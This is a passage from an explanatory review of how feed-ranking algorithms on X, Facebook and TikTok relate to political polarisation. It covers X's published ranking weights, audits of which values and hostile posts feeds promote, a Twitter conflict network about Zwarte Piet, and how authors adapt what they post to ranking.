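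Trials also miss effects that built up before they began. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't detect the cumulative effect of years on Facebook, and recommend longer trials and trials with new users. New users are especially interesting given the results from X, because they haven't yet built a network with the algorithm's help.

A platform could measure some of the wider effects by randomising whole communities, such as towns whose residents mostly follow each other. It might change 10% of feeds in some towns and 90% in others, then survey people whose own feeds had stayed the same. If those people became less polarised in the 90% towns than in the 10% towns, the change must have reached them through others. The precision of the result would depend more on the number of towns than on the number of users, so the trial would have to be very large, and ties between towns would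 blur the comparison. Outside researchers could try something similar on networks such as Bluesky, where they can build feeds without the company's permission, as Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out. They would still need most of a community to choose the new feed.

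## Observations of ranking on live platforms

Most of the simulations assume that a feed favours people with similar opinions, similar traits or shared friends. Researchers can check whether real feeds do this by reading the code and documents that companies publish. They can also audit a feed by recording what it shows and comparing that with another feed, such as a chronological one.

### What goes into a score on X

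X published new ranking code in January 2026 and has updated it repeatedly since. According to the notes to the May release (X, 2026), the main feed (For You) combines posts from accounts the user follows with strangers' posts that a machine-learning system finds. A single model, based on xAI's language model Grok, then ranks them all. X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The model instead learns what is relevant to a user from that user's past likes, replies, shares and other reactions.

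None of the signals in these descriptions represents a political opinion. *x-algo*, a developer's analysis of the May release, describes a ranking model that uses the reader's past reactions and codes identifying the reader, the author and the post. BestHub's *Inside X's New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline* lists other data that X added in May, including the topics a user follows, a post's language and the overlap between the reader's and the author's mutual follows (accounts that follow them back).

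The score itself is a weighted sum of predicted reactions. X's August release included the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives these for the newest release, from about the beginning of December:

| Predicted reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Reply, if reader and author follow each other | 20 |
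| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the list may contain mistakes. Outsiders can't check that X runs exactly the code it publishes, and Mick found that at least one switch affecting the newest changes is missing from the published code.

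According to Mick, X puts extra limits on posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. It shows only original posts from these accounts, not reposts or replies. X may test a new post by someone with fewer than 50,000 followers by placing it about 16th in the feeds of strangers who read its language. Early likes help decide which posts get this test. Many of those likes presumably come from the author's followers, so people who already like an author's views probably strongly influence whether strangers see that author's posts.

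### From signals to selection rules

Most of these signals have a counterpart in the models.

| Signal on X | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Whether the reader follows the author | The network of contacts |
| Overlap in mutual follows | Matching by shared friends |
| Past reactions | Collaborative filtering |
| Followed topics and language | Non-opinion attributes in Kozitsin's matrix F |
| Predicted likes, replies and shares | Engagement ranking |
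| Predicted blocks, mutes and "not interested" | None |

Sîrbu and colleagues' rule depends on the distance between two people's opinions, which does not appear in the table. The rule could still describe the outcome on X if people mostly react to posts they agree with, because their past reactions would then indicate their opinions, much as Kamal's hunting guide did. But the strength of the bias would depend on both users' behaviour and X's weights, so it would change whenever either did.

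Even where a live platform has a counterpart to a modelled rule, the details can matter. In Franco and Couto's model, a suggestion is more likely the more friends two people share. BestHub describes the Jaccard index, which divides the number of mutual follows two people share by the total they have between them, counting shared ones once. Suppose Ana has ten mutual follows and shares four of them with Ben, who also has ten, and eight with a celebrity who has 1,000. By Franco and Couto's rule with η = 1, the celebrity is twice as good a match as Ben. By the Jaccard index, Ben scores 25% (4 out of 16) and the celebrity 0.8% (8 out of 1,002). The Jaccard index therefore favours small, close circles more than a count of shared friends does. BestHub's list doesn't show how much weight X's model gives to this index.

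X also places suggested accounts among the posts in its feed, and it gives a post a higher score when it predicts that the post will lead to a follow. The models, by contrast, treat feed ranking and link recommendation as separate interventions.

### When arguments count as engagement

People reply to posts they agree with and to posts that annoy them, so the weight a feed gives replies affects how often it shows users their opponents' posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites Twitter's 2023 code, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

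X has since reduced this incentive, at least for strangers' posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes an August 2026 comment by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. Bier added that in July X began giving predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend. If the 20 points in Mick's list are a reply's base value multiplied by 15, a reply to a stranger's post is now worth about 1.3 points, or two likes.

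The next table applies these weights to made-up chances that a reader reacts to three strangers' posts. Scores are in units of one like. The last column also subtracts 79 likes for a predicted "not interested", the ratio in Mick's list.

| Author's opinion | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score if a reply is worth 27 likes | Score if a reply is worth 2 likes | Score with "not interested" too |
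|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reader's | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Moderately distant | 4% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Opposed | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

With the 2023 weight on replies, the opponent's post ranks first by a wide margin. With the lower weight, the like-minded post ranks first and the moderately distant one last. Once the ranking counts "not interested", the order is the same as in a model that matches people by similarity. The reader behaves the same way in every case, and the system never uses anyone's opinion.

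A simulation that assumes a fixed preference for similar people would therefore match this reader's feed under some weights and predict the reverse order under others. It would be much more accurate for someone who never argues, because that person's likes alone would put the close post first. Arguments between people who follow each other still count heavily, because a reply between them is worth about 28 likes.

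### Which values does X's feed favour?

To audit X's feed, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. A language model then scored the posts on 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and caring. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

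The algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts expressing care for others or concern for nature. Epstein and colleagues compared the algorithm's order of values with the importance participants gave to each value. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
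|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favours | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the algorithm favours, second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The correlation for the posts available from followed accounts was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. People had therefore chosen accounts that suited their values, but the algorithm favoured the posts that suited them less. Participants from both parties noticed only part of this, and thought the feed's values matched their own slightly more than they conflicted with them.

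Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, and that the system learns from these replies to show them more such posts. This would be a feedback loop like the one in the model by Germano and colleagues, but driven by anger instead of approval. The evidence for it is thin, because the data on participants' own behaviour cover only 961 reactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions (about 65) were replies.

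The study also seems to use a single estimate, for all users, of how much the algorithm favours each value. A feed that promoted tradition equally for everyone would then look misaligned for most Democrats and less so for Republicans, even if it had learned nothing about what angers any particular user. Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The researchers call for an experiment to test the loop.

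The values expressed in posts are also an imperfect guide to whose posts people see. A post about tradition that a Democrat sees can come from another Democrat, and an angry post can express care for others. The audit covered only followed accounts, so it can't show how the algorithm treats posts from accounts users don't follow.

X has since rebuilt the system that Epstein and colleagues observed. Bier says that the July 2026 change cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he does not define ragebait or give data, and X did not answer 404 Media's questions. In October, Elon Musk said that the company was developing models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether this will show people more or fewer posts from opponents, since people may read an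 infuriating post to the end.

Frequent changes like these have long been a problem for audits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had updated its 2023 file once before the article appeared.

### Hostile posts and the choice of comparison

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side than a reverse-chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not have picked hostility from many possible outcomes after seeing the data.

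A model based only on the distance between opinions can't represent the effect of hostility, because it treats a friendly post and a hostile one from the same person alike. If a Democrat sees a fellow Democrat insulting Republicans, this would count as a like-minded meeting, even though the post may increase dislike. Piccardi and colleagues found that extra hostile posts from a user's own side made feelings towards the other party colder. If the Democrat sees a Republican insulting Democrats, this would count as a meeting across the divide, and a model with assimilation would predict that the two move closer together.

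Milli and colleagues also explored ranking by what users say they want to see, which might avoid rewarding posts that people react to but dislike. However, a feed that followed users' stated values too closely could show them only content that agrees with those values. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be a dark prospect.

How much an algorithm seems to separate people depends on the feed an audit compares it with. In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds, which show the accounts they follow, and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds, an increase of about 70%. But if conservatives wrote 40% of all political posts on X, their share of the algorithmic feed would be about three-quarters lower than in a random sample of the platform.

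Audits and simulations seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Sîrbu and colleagues compare a biased feed with random meetings in a whole population, so their measure of bias would include people's choice of whom to follow. Audits that use a chronological feed as the baseline leave that choice out. They can therefore show that ranking adds opponents' posts to a feed even when most of the posts in it are like-minded.

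A chronological feed is not neutral either, because an activist who posts 40 times a day takes up 40 times as much of it as a friend who posts once. An algorithm that spaces out posts by the same author may therefore appear to favour moderate views when it is only limiting repetition. In the trial on X, however, the algorithm showed more posts by activists and demoted traditional news outlets (Nature Asia, 2026).

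In a 2015 study of Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic separated the effect of ranking from the effect of users' own choices, and found that users' choices had the larger effect. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the 2018 update and later changes to the feed.

Researchers can avoid the problem of past choices by creating accounts that have none. TikTok suits this method because its For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with "sock puppets", accounts that researchers control, and found a systematic partisan skew. Like the skew on X, it resembles an asymmetric matrix F more than a preference for similar people. But a sock puppet follows a script, so it can't show how the feed would respond to a person who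 gets bored or angry or starts an argument.

These audits all measure which posts users are shown, not how those posts influence them. A Democrat whose feed contains twice as many conservative posts may scroll past them all. Audits can therefore help researchers choose a selection rule, but they give no information about the influence rule.

### When contact across the divide is hostile

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether echo chambers exist on Twitter, partly because they looked at different kinds of contact. *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) shows this with a single debate, about Zwarte Piet, a character in Dutch Sinterklaas celebrations whom white people play in blackface. Supporters see the character as a harmless tradition, while opponents see it as racist. The paper uses about 430,000 tweets about Zwarte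 Piet from December 2017 to May 2019.

The researchers labelled a sample of tweets by hand according to whether the author agreed or disagreed with the user mentioned. They then trained a program to classify the rest, and combined mentions and retweets into one network with positive and negative ties.

| Type of tie | Result |
|---|---|
| Retweets | 3.5% cross the divide |
| Mentions | 64.5% cross the divide |
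| Positive and negative ties, within a camp | 96.6% are positive |
| Positive and negative ties, between camps | 81.6% are negative |

In the combined network of retweets and mentions, people mostly support their own side and attack the other. A researcher who studied only retweets would conclude that the camps rarely interact, while one who studied only mentions would see frequent exchange between them.

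The figure for mentions is also hard to explain by a preference for similar people, which could never raise contact across opinions above 50% in the earlier example about age. The share of mentions between camps could exceed 50% without any preference for opponents if one camp made most of the mentions and the other received most of them. Unless that happened here, people in this debate sought out opponents more often than chance would predict.

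These results change how researchers should read some of the evidence against filter bubbles. Sceptics such as Bruns point out that users often have contact with the other side. In Mäs and Flache's argument model, such contact spreads counter-arguments and keeps a population from splitting. But an insult carries few arguments, so a population in which 15% of meetings cross the divide may be less safe from polarisation than the model suggests. Users that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulated with language models also moved much less towards a post when it included a dismissive sentence, although language models are uncertain evidence about people.

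Keuchenius and colleagues go further and suggest that conflict with outsiders and solidarity within each camp reinforce each other, and that this drives polarisation. Their network can't establish this, because most people in the dispute had already taken sides. The network would look much the same if people had first become polarised for other reasons and then started insulting each other.

The debate was unusually bitter, and the network also leaves out anyone who neither posted nor was mentioned, such as someone who quietly read an opponent's tweet and found it reasonable. The data don't record what Twitter's algorithm showed to whom, so we can't tell whether these fights resulted from its ranking or from users seeking them out. A model could represent the main finding by giving each meeting a tone as well as a pair of opinions, with hostility more likely between camps.

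### How ranking changes what people post

Audits and trials treat the supply of posts as fixed. David Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking also changes this supply. Ranking gives some messages more attention, people learn which messages spread and post accordingly, and over time the posts available for everyone to read change. Clementson writes about misinformation, but the argument applies equally to hostile or extreme opinions.

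The mixed results of the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X don't rule out that ranking algorithms change what people write. The treated users and the control group choose from posts by the same authors, who have already adapted to the algorithm, so the groups may differ little even if this effect is large.

An audit that compares ranked and chronological feeds could be misled if authors change what they post in response to ranking. Suppose half of all posts are angry, and ranking gives an angry post twice the exposure of a calm one. Two-thirds of what people see in the ranked feed is then angry, compared with half in a chronological feed. If authors notice and make two-thirds of their posts angry, the ranked feed becomes 80% angry and the chronological feed 67%.

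| | Angry posts, chronological feed | Angry posts, ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before authors adapt | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| After authors adapt | 67% | 80% | 13 points |

An audit would report that the algorithm's effect had shrunk, even though both feeds had become angrier because of it.

There is good evidence that people try to adapt to ranking. Mick's account of X's code is largely advice on how to write posts that score well. *x-algo*, a tool based on an analysis of the same code, helps users score and improve their posts. X seems to expect this. According to Mick, it added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X states that predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its ranking, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force.

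None of this shows that ranking has made political posts more extreme. People who read ranking code are mostly trying to gain followers, and most users have probably never heard of its weights. Users could still learn from experience, by noticing that their angriest post got the most replies.

Researchers could use X's published weights to test the idea. They could follow the same authors before and after a dated change, such as the one to replies in July 2026, and see whether those who had relied on angry replies began to write differently. A comparison group on another platform would help rule out the news as the cause. If the posts changed only months after the weights did, experiments lasting a few weeks would have been too short to detect this.
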